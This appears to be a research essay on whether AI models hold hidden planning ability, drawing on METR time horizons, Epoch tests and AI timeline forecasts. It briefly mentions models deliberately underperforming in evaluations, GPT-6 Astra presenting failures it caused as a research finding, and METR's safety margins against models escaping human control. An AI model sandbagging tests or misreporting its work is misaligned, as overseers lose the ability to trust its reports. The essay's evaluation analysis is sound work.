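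According to Redwood Research, fine-tuning should bring out a hidden ability if the training penalises the model for doing worse than it can and the penalty changes its behaviour. The first condition fails if the model learns from demonstrators who are worse at the task than it could be, since even perfect imitation would fall short. It can also fail if the best approach for a model is one that no person would use. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to imitate the experts might have lowered their results. Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but someone still has to recognise good work. A model could also underperform deliberately, which would make a poor result even weaker evidence that the ability is missing.

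Choosing the training tasks is also difficult. If they closely resemble the test, the model may do well because it learned the skill during training. If they are very different, the training may fail to bring out a hidden ability. Redwood Research makes this point about safety tests, but it applies equally to the planning overhang, and it is one reason the studies of reinforcement learning are so hard to interpret.

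If a model kept failing at Blocksworld or at fixing software issues after serious training, that would be decent evidence that it lacks the ability. Repeated failure at planning a business or a research programme would be weak evidence, because neither fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning has a good training signal for those tasks.

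## What successive models and real use show

Since 2023, developers have released a long series of models, most with better post-training and scaffolds than the last. If these improvements had unlocked a large amount of hidden planning ability, it might show in what those models could do.

### What a released overhang would look like

Suppose the best model can complete tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every six months. Suppose also that models have hidden planning ability that would quadruple this length. Developers might find one method that releases all of it in month six, or many small methods that release it evenly over two years.

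| Month | Nothing released | All released in month 6 | Released evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 6 | 2 hours | 8 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 12 | 4 hours | 16 hours | 8 hours |
| 18 | 8 hours | 32 hours | 23 hours |
| 24 | 16 hours | 64 hours | 64 hours |

In the sudden release, the trend jumps by a factor of four and then continues doubling every six months. In the even release, it doubles every four months, which looks the same as faster progress of any other kind. We could recognise the even release from the numbers alone only when the hidden ability ran out and the doubling time returned to six months.

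An overhang can also exist without showing up in the trend. Developers have always improved prompts, scaffolds and post-training alongside pretraining, so the historical trend already includes whatever hidden ability they unlocked in the past. If they keep unlocking it at the same rate, the trend stays straight. A straight trend is therefore evidence against a sudden unlocking, but hardly any evidence that there is no overhang.

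### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR has the best-known record of this kind. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In a post of the same name (2025), METR justified measuring length by saying that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than doing the single steps, a difficulty that bears directly on planning.

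METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For tasks without reliable times, it uses estimates. It then tries out scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks, chooses one, and runs the model six times on each task in a separate test set. Finally, it fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

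chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a task takes a person, h is the time horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%.

On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. Making GPT-5 more consistent would help mostly with the tasks that had mixed results.

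Because METR chooses a scaffold for each model, its chart already includes a fair amount of elicitation. METR found no further gain from using Claude Code or Codex instead. But it rarely tries new methods on old models. If someone discovered in 2026 how to double what a 2024 model could do, the chart would not show the improvement until a new model used the discovery.

### METR's record

The figures up to Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision that increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, so its current figures may differ slightly from these. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives METR's estimate for Opus 4.6.

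| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
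| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart. It estimated the model's horizon at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. METR published a new version of the chart in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the new chart shows GPT-6 Astra with a horizon of about a work week, and the horizon doubling every 3.6 months.

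A doubling time of 3.6 months is much shorter than METR's original estimate of seven months. It multiplies the horizon by 10 in a year, rather than by 3.3. But the seven-month figure is an average that goes back to 2019, and the doubling time depends heavily on the starting year.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
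| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the top row uses their old scores in both columns.)

The faster pace had already appeared in the January figures, in which METR estimated a doubling every 89 days for models since 2024. A doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is slower than that. The two figures use different tasks, so they don't show that progress has slowed, but they also don't show a new acceleration during 2026. The change seems to have happened around 2024.

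The choice of tasks also affects the trend. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days largely because METR changed the tasks, which lowered the time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Errors in the human times matter less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend with uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but an error that affects all the tasks equally doesn't change the doubling time. The doubling time could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

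### A jump or a steeper slope

Reasoning models arrived between GPT-4o and o3, and METR's figures for that period look like a jump. In the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, the time horizon grew by half a doubling. In the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, it doubled more than four times, or about once every two and a half months. From o3 to Opus 4.5, it doubled about once every five months.

Part of this jump may come from the way METR measures difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are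 tenfold increases.

GPT-4o's horizon was in this easy range and o3's was well beyond it. If 30-minute tasks were no harder than 5-minute ones, only the rise from 30 minutes to o3's horizon would count as progress. That would be two doublings in 11 months, about the same pace as in the months that followed, so there would be no jump. This assumption is too strong, because the 30-minute tasks are at least a little harder.

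Other measures do show a jump. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested eight kinds of curve on four measures: METR's time horizon, Epoch's general index of AI capabilities (the ECI), an index of maths tests, and an index for WeirdML, a programming test. Epoch fitted each curve to the earlier models and checked how well the curve predicted the later ones. On every measure except WeirdML, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

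The hypothesis can explain the jump to a higher start as a one-off release of hidden ability. It explains the steeper slope less well, since that would require hidden ability to be released repeatedly. The evidence for the jump is also weaker than the evidence for the acceleration, because several smoothly accelerating curves without a jump also predicted the later models well.

Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers have not trained for these conditions. If reasoning had unlocked a general ability to plan, one would expect some sign of it on this test. However, Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

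Developers then greatly expanded reinforcement learning, which gave any remaining hidden ability a good chance to appear. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that this could bring an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. METR's estimate for GPT-5 that month was a little over two hours. Progress in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but there were no very large jumps, even though several companies had trained models much bigger than GPT-4. This is evidence against a large store of hidden ability that more reinforcement learning would have released all at once.

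### Other explanations for the faster trend

Hidden ability is only one possible cause of the acceleration. Developers began using much more computation at about the same time, both for reinforcement learning and for generating each answer. Reinforcement learning could grow quickly while it was a small part of the training budget. Once it is a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget, and the trend should fall back towards its old slope. The 3.6-month doubling in November shows no sign of this slowdown yet.

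This explanation overlaps with the hypothesis, because extra training may bring out hidden ability. But developers spent large and rising budgets on these gains, so if they were releasing an overhang, only a developer could have afforded to release it.

Better training material could also have produced the acceleration. Epoch's three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and maths, subjects that developers have deliberately targeted and in which a computer can check the answers. New practice problems in those subjects would raise the scores without unlocking any hidden ability, and would do little to improve results on a test like WeirdML.

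AI systems now do some of the research themselves, which may explain part of the recent pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this using the company's internal data. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's capabilities have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

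Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that AI would need to speed up researchers' own work by a factor of about 4 to 9 to double the overall pace of AI progress, because progress also depends on chips for training and experiments. Anthropic's staff informally put the factor at about 12.

This speed-up began too late to explain the change around 2024, but it complicates any later search for an overhang. A steeper slope in 2026 could mean that AI researchers are building better models or finding ways to draw more ability out of existing ones, and the trend would look the same either way.

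### What saturated tests can hide

METR's January set of 228 tasks includes only 31 that take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. Once a model completes nearly all the shorter tasks, its estimated time horizon depends on a few long ones whose lengths are mostly estimates. This is why the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 12 times the lower end, a gap equivalent to about 13 months of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the intervals suggest, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which is the same for every model. Even so, a one-time jump equal to several months of progress would be hard to detect among the newest models.

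A real jump can look like a plateau when models are near a test's ceiling, because a model that can carry out a two-day project and one that can carry out a two-month project would both complete almost every task. Adding tasks raises the ceiling but can create false jumps, as when GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55% in January although the model had not changed. Anyone looking for a jump should therefore compare models on the same tasks, with enough still unsolved.

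### Benchmarks and real work

Most of METR's tasks are also tidier than ordinary work. They are self-contained, and a program can check the results against clear criteria, whereas real work usually draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with a project. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when the scoring covers the work as a whole instead of only what a program can check.

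For the November update, METR added tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

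Epoch AI tested models on its staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. Epoch would still have rejected or revised their work on every task if a person had submitted it, so the score does not mean that the models could do 65% of the work. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than on open-ended work.

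In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested the next versions and four other models, and again none met the standard. However, the average score excludes a basic chart-making task, which Epoch had removed from the trial because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Epoch now partly automates that task. If Epoch removes each task once models can do it, the average will understate how much work models have taken over.

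AI companies have similar evidence from their own research. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI published more detailed measurements in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex programming tasks on inference, the running of trained models.

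A success rate of 46% on such tasks suggests a 50% horizon of two to three hours. METR estimated a horizon of one work week for GPT-6 Astra, which is about 15 times as long. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI's researchers may use different models and they choose which tasks to delegate.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the same kind of comparison at 80% reliability, using OpenAI's November report and Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. METR has no reliable measurements for the newest models, so Naam uses estimates of their METR horizons based on their scores on Epoch's index. For the same models, the estimated horizon is 33 times the internal one at OpenAI and 41 times the internal one at Google. The estimate for the best model available on 1 September is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's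 of about 9 minutes. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict. Naam concludes that forecasters should stop extrapolating from the benchmark.

This is a strong objection to reading a METR horizon as the length of job that a company can hand over to a model. It is weaker evidence about planning, because the 12-minute figure probably has little to do with plan length. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. If agents had a constant chance of failing per minute, as in Ord's half-life model, and completed 80% of 12-minute tasks, they would complete only about 4% of tasks lasting two hours and 48 minutes. Something other than length must therefore explain many of the failures.

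Some jobs may fail whatever their length, perhaps because the request is unclear or the agent can't open a file it needs. If a fifth of all jobs were like this, success would never exceed 80%, and the 80% horizon would be close to zero no matter how well the model planned. Naam discusses impossible tasks as one of three objections to the comparison.

### Missing ability or poor elicitation

If poor elicitation caused the whole gap between benchmarks and real work, the overhang would be large. Naam's ratios of 33 and 41 are a little over five doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at the current pace. But the gap could also exist because the benchmarks test a narrower ability than the work requires.

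Missing context is a good reason to suspect poor elicitation. METR compares its time horizons to what a new employee or a freelancer could do, because someone who knows the project well would be much faster. A new employee would also struggle with a vague request about an unfamiliar program, but that would not mean they could not plan. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, a capable model did very badly when its harness discarded information it needed.

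Some failures are harder to explain this way. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment for Epoch, it set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Astra had the relevant information, because it had chosen the limit itself. A prompt telling it to check the token limit might have prevented the mistake, but whoever wrote that prompt would already have known what to look for. In the graphic design task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though Epoch had supplied many examples of its style.

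OpenAI's results for inference programming are ambiguous. A computer can test much of this code, and developers have trained models heavily on programming, so a lack of suitable training is a less convincing explanation for poor performance here than it would be in choosing a research direction. But the code may also depend on knowledge of the company's systems that its engineers have never written down.

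Experiments could help separate the two explanations. The simplest would be to give the same model and a newcomer the documents, past decisions and access that an experienced employee has. If the model then met the standard, the obstacle was missing context. If only the newcomer improved, the model probably lacked an ability that the person had.

Another experiment would collect many attempts at an open-ended task and have experts judge them without knowing which model or method produced each one. Suppose METR's researchers had reviewed 30 designs for new tests and rejected them all. The true share of useful designs could still be as high as 10%, and a set of 50 would then almost certainly contain at least one. Finding a useful design would show that the model had the ability to produce one, but the model would also have to recognise it. The poor scores on philosophical arguments suggest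 that this may be difficult, although judging arguments and judging tests are different skills.

Researchers could get stronger evidence by fine-tuning a model on a few dozen examples of good research plans and then testing it on a different kind of judgment, such as deciding which experiments to abandon. A large improvement there would be hard to explain as imitation of the examples.

Some sceptics have proposed comparing older and newer models, which would provide the most direct evidence. Epoch could give Fable 5.1 the best scaffold and prompts now available, rerun it on the tasks it failed in October, and compare its results with those of Fable 5.2 at default settings. If the older model caught up, poor elicitation explained at least some of its weakness. If it remained well behind after several serious attempts, the newer model's advantage probably came from its training.

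## How to allow for hidden planning ability in a forecast

Until someone runs comparisons like these, the right amount to add to the trend for hidden ability is usually zero. Developers have been unlocking hidden ability for years, and a trend line fitted to their models already includes those gains.

### Counting the same gain twice

A forecast that extends the trend in time horizons already includes gains from better elicitation, such as improved scaffolds and prompts, so adding them again for a planning overhang counts them twice. Suppose the best model has a 40-hour time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, the latest pace on METR's chart. After a year, or 3.3 doublings, it would reach about 403 hours. Suppose also that a quarter of those doublings come from better elicitation and the rest from new training, though nobody has measured the real share. Multiplying the 403 hours by a further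 1.8 or so for a year of better elicitation would give about 718 hours, which the trend would not reach until three months later.

The higher figure would be right if elicitation were about to improve twice as fast as before, which would cut the doubling time from 3.6 months to 2.9. A large overhang should therefore change a forecast only if there is reason to expect developers to release it faster than they have so far, or to find a single gain much bigger than those in the record.

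If developers had nearly used up the hidden ability, the quarter of progress that came from it would disappear. The doubling time would rise to 4.8 months, and the horizon after a year would be 226 hours. Someone who thinks there is no overhang left should therefore forecast slower progress than the trend, unless they also think elicitation contributed nothing in the past.

Trends differ in how much of the gain from scaffolds they include. METR picks a scaffold for each model, so its trend includes much of that gain. A trend from tests that use the same simple scaffold for every model leaves most of it out, but still includes whatever developers have trained into the models.

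### Turning a gain into months

If the time horizon starts at H and doubles every T months, after t months it is H × 2^(t/T). A one-time gain that multiplies the horizon by g has the same effect as moving along the trend by

months gained = T × log2(g)

| One-time gain | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2.1 months | 4.1 months |
| 2 times | 3.6 months | 7 months |
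| 4 times | 7.2 months | 14 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 23 months |

In the example, the 40-hour horizon grows to about 127 hours in six months on the ordinary trend. With a fourfold gain it reaches about 508 hours, which the ordinary trend would reach 7.2 months later. At the seven-month doubling time that METR first reported, the same gain equals 14 months of progress. An overhang of a given size therefore equals fewer months of progress when progress is faster.

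The effect of a change in the doubling time is small at first and keeps growing, while a one-time gain is always worth the same number of months. Cutting the doubling time from 3.6 months to 2.9 has a smaller effect than a one-time fourfold gain for the first 29 months and a larger effect after that.

The difficult part is finding g, since most experiments report scores, not time horizons. METR's curve gives a rough conversion. On that curve, the odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^β, so multiplying the horizon h by g multiplies the odds by g^β. It follows that

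g = (odds after / odds before)^(1/β)

This assumes that all the tasks are about the same length, and it gives a g for only one kind of task. Better harnesses multiplied scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games, but METR found no gain from swapping one good programming scaffold for another. The same sort of change can therefore have a very large g on puzzle games and a g of about 1 on software.

### A forecast at two levels of elicitation

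In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (early 2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues made separate forecasts for models with little elicitation and models with a lot. They fitted a straight line from release date to rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and then an S-shaped curve from that rating to the score on each test. On older tests, this method's typical error for the best models was about 10 percentage points.

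The forecasts covered SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems. The low forecast used scores from 17 models run in one simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, with each run stopped after 50 messages. The high forecast added the best scores from public leaderboards, where the scaffolds often made several attempts or included prompts written for the test.

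| | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 | 54% | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified reaches 90% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Cybench in January 2026 | 55% | 66% |
| Cybench reaches 90% | June 2027 | December 2026 |

So the difference in elicitation amounted to about 22 months on one test and six on Cybench. Pimpale and colleagues think the gap on Cybench was smaller because people had put far less effort into scaffolds for it. The gap therefore partly reflects past effort, and a small gap is poor evidence that little ability remains hidden.

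They also had a direct comparison for one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in their scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. METR's estimates of the time horizons of two Claude and GPT models at 50% and 80% reliability imply a β between 0.8 and 1, so the rise from 33% to 62.2% corresponds to a three- or fourfold increase in time horizon. The doubling time in 2024 was about 185 days, according to ryan_greenblatt, so the better scaffold was equivalent to roughly 10 to 13 months of progress. This was a large elicitation gap, although some of it came from extra computation and from tuning to the test.

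The gap had shrunk by November 2025, when Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 and the maintainers of SWE-bench got about 74% from the same model with mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal scaffold. The high forecast was about 6 points too high, and the low forecast was about 20 points too low. These scaffolds were not the ones in the original study, and scores bunch together near the top of any test, but the gap of about 7 points is still far smaller than the 33 points forecast.

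Pimpale and colleagues had warned that almost all their data predated reasoning models, which might beat even the high forecast. Instead, these models did much better in simple scaffolds and slightly worse than expected in the best ones. The most likely reason is that developers trained models to do on their own what the elaborate scaffolds of 2024 had made them do, such as reproducing a bug, testing a fix and trying again. Raising the high forecast further to allow for better scaffolds would have made it less accurate.

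### Pricing gains in training compute

In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed an earlier measure of these gains that used computing power instead of time. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. If a prompt lifts a model to the score of another model trained with five times as much compute, the prompt's gain is 5. From published results on prompts, scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning, they estimated that most of these methods had a gain of more than 5, and some of more than 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

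These figures support the idea that some overhangs are large and take few resources to release. The same formula converts them into time. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute in large pretraining runs doubles about every nine months. At that pace, compute growth would take 21 months to match a gain of 5 and 39 months to match a gain of 20. Both figures overestimate the wait, because developers also improve their algorithms during that time. A survey of published methods also favours the methods that worked, on the tasks they worked on, and their gains don't simply multiply when combined. For example, two prompts that both make a model check its work may help little more than one.

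The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, still uses a version of this idea in its model of AI progress. The model converts software improvements into "effective compute", the amount of training compute that would have produced the same capability. In August 2026, the group acknowledged that this requires choosing a measure of capability first, and called the idea that a single quantity of training compute determines capability "increasingly fraught". The model's website now shows Epoch's general index of capabilities by default. A forecaster can use this index to convert an elicitation gain into months of progress without estimating training compute, provided that the method helps across the many tests in the index. The best models gain about 15 points a year, so a method that added 5 points to an existing model would be worth four months of progress.

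### A forecast that lasted a few weeks

In mid-January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave a one-in-five chance to less than about 15 hours and the same chance to more than about 40. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. With ten months left, Cotra no longer found it very plausible that agents would fail half the time at 24-hour tasks in December, and she raised her guess to over 100 hours.

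A sudden release of hidden ability could cause a miss like this, but so could assuming the wrong doubling time. When Cotra made the forecast, the record horizon was about five hours, set by Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Growing from there to 24 hours in 13 months requires a doubling every 5.7 months. With a doubling every four months, the horizon would reach 48 hours, which is above the top of her range. METR's estimate for models since 2024, published later in January, is a doubling every 89 days, which gives about 108 hours.

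The later record also fits a steady, fast trend. GPT-6 Astra, which was available by September, had a horizon of about a work week. Starting from five hours in November 2025, the horizon would reach 34 hours by September if it doubled every 3.6 months, and 53 hours if it doubled every 89 days. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between, but no jump is needed to explain the result. Better elicitation may have contributed to the fast trend, but METR's failure to get more out of Opus 4.5 with Claude Code suggests that most of the improvement came from new training.

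Cotra describes one way a sudden gain could happen. A one-hour task is nearly impossible to split among several people, because each action depends on everything before it. A project that takes a person a month is fairly easy to split, and one that takes years nearly always has to be split. If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, then agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the shorter tasks. The missing part would be a scaffold for organising them, and with that scaffold, g in the conversion formula would have no obvious limit.

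She doubts that this will fully work. People on a long project benefit from understanding the whole of it in ways that tickets and design documents don't capture, and it might take two months just to split a six-month project into pieces that workers without that understanding could do. But she thinks it might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, since agents are cheap to run and can keep far better records than people have the patience to keep. This is a more specific reason to expect a sudden gain than most, and it concerns planning directly. It also implies that the gain should come roughly when the horizon at high reliability passes a week or two.

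Hidden planning ability may appear first in software that is easy to check. Agents had already written a C compiler and a browser from precise specifications, work that would take a person weeks or months, and Cotra put their time horizon on such tasks above 100 hours when METR measured 12. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts a horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. A forecaster should therefore keep separate horizons for different kinds of work, since a tenfold gain on compilers need not change the forecast for research planning.

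### Current forecasts mostly change the rate

The AI Futures Project publishes some of the most detailed forecasts of when AI will automate AI research. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports how two forecasters revised their estimates after the release of Opus 4.6. Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland cut his to 4.5, so neither treated the new model as a one-time gain. Kokotajlo also decided that a lower time horizon would be enough to automate programming. His median date for an Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

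The August update added a simpler method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. It assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant pace. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Hidden ability would enter this calculation as before. A scaffold that raised the present uplift from 2 to 3 would double uplift minus 1 and bring the date forward by five months.

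In August, the AI Futures Project made three assumptions that matter here. Its default is steady exponential growth, though in its full model growth becomes faster than exponential as full automation approaches. Its forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. And its model now requires developers to train a new system before they can benefit from better software, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. This last assumption is sensible for new training methods but not for prompts and scaffolds, which work on existing models. If elicitation could supply a large share of future gains, the training delay would slow progress less than the model implies.

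Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, noted that their data did not precisely account for a rumoured "pretraining overhang" that might push progress above the trend in 2026. A pretraining overhang falls outside the planning overhang hypothesis, but his comment shows that the group considers one-off gains, even if it adjusts for them only by judgment.

The November update was a response to METR's finding that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI itself accounts for a speed-up of 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. They kept the model but discarded the simulated futures that did not match the new estimate. In the rest, the median date for a Superhuman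 AI Researcher, which would make a company's human researchers unnecessary, was February 2027. The median was later when they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 times in May. After weighing this against simpler extrapolations, all the forecasters expected the milestone in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down.

This is also a change of rate, and its cause is disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that more computing power for experiments is a likely driver. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but thinks some people are overreacting and should have made much of the update months earlier, based on what the companies were already reporting. Neither author needs hidden planning ability to explain the data.

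Assumptions about the rate of progress also move these forecasts much further than any plausible one-time gain would. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures model because a single parameter, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) adapted the November model and assumed that AI improves slowly at judging whether a research result will matter in the real world. This moved the date for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything from June 2027 to February 2029. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a one-time gain would have to multiply the time horizon by 47 to offset those 20 months. Forecasters with limited time would therefore do better to spend most of it on estimating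 the rate.

### Safety margins

Safety evaluators have to treat hidden ability differently from forecasters, because they need a level of ability that models are unlikely to exceed, while a forecaster mostly wants the most likely level. METR's November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a good numerical example of a margin for hidden ability. The model had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. METR wanted to know whether OpenAI's models might become dangerous in the next six months, either by speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold or by surviving and running on their own outside human control.

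METR resampled its data many times to get a range of possible growth rates and a range of possible horizons for the current model. It then assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days before the release, extended each growth rate forward, and took the 97.5th percentile. This gave a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR judged that most reasonable versions of the calculation would give a horizon below 20 hours, and that this was still too low for either danger.

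The calculation excludes sudden gains by design. METR states that it cannot rule out a break in the trend from an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in compute. The margin can still cover a moderate overhang, though this leaves less room for the errors it was meant to cover. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach about 7.6 hours in six months. A twofold gain from better elicitation would raise that to 15 hours, above the main estimate but below 20 hours. A fourfold gain would raise it to 31 hours, above both.

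METR also looked for signs that it had underestimated the current model:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger token budget | Little benefit beyond 5 million tokens per attempt, out of 32 million allowed |
| OpenAI's Codex scaffold | Horizon below an hour |
| Simple scaffold that summarises old turns | Probably worse than METR's own |
| Seven faulty tasks removed | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Faulty tasks removed and cheating counted as success | about 5 hours 15 minutes |

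The scaffold tests used slightly different tasks, so their results are only approximate. OpenAI also assured METR that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify this independently, but it is useful for evaluators to ask, since a developer is more likely than anyone else to know of a better method. Such checks cannot cover methods that nobody has found yet. The last row shows that the most generous scoring rules nearly double the horizon, as much as a decent elicitation gain would.

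METR was confident partly because agents do worse in messy, real settings than on its tasks. It mentions agents that solve hour-long programming problems but make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. It therefore treats the benchmark as a rough upper limit on real-world ability. That limit holds up fairly well even if the planning overhang in messy work is large, because better elicitation that closed the whole gap would only bring agents up to the benchmark figure, which the margin already covers. The limit would fail if a new method raised performance on both the benchmark and messy work.

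It is hard to tell whether the forecast held. By the spring, METR had estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, which is above 13 hours 25 minutes, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic had deployed the model internally by 24 February. However, the forecast covered only OpenAI's models, and in January METR had changed its tasks in a way that raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. The same adjustment would raise 13 hours 25 minutes to about 21 hours. A six-month margin needs to allow for changes in the measurement as well as in the models, and this one was at best barely wide enough for the industry as a whole.

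### If new training stopped

If developers stop training new models, warnings about double counting no longer apply. The old trend ends, and further progress comes mainly from whatever hidden ability remains in existing models. The amount of hidden ability hardly affects an ordinary forecast, but in this case it limits how much more progress is possible.

If elicitation supplied a quarter of the doublings before the halt and continued at the same pace afterwards, the 40-hour model's horizon would double every 14.4 months and reach 71 hours after a year, compared with 403 hours without a halt. If the remaining overhang were fourfold, progress would stop at 160 hours after about 29 months. If someone unlocked all of it in the first week, the horizon would jump to 160 hours and stay there.

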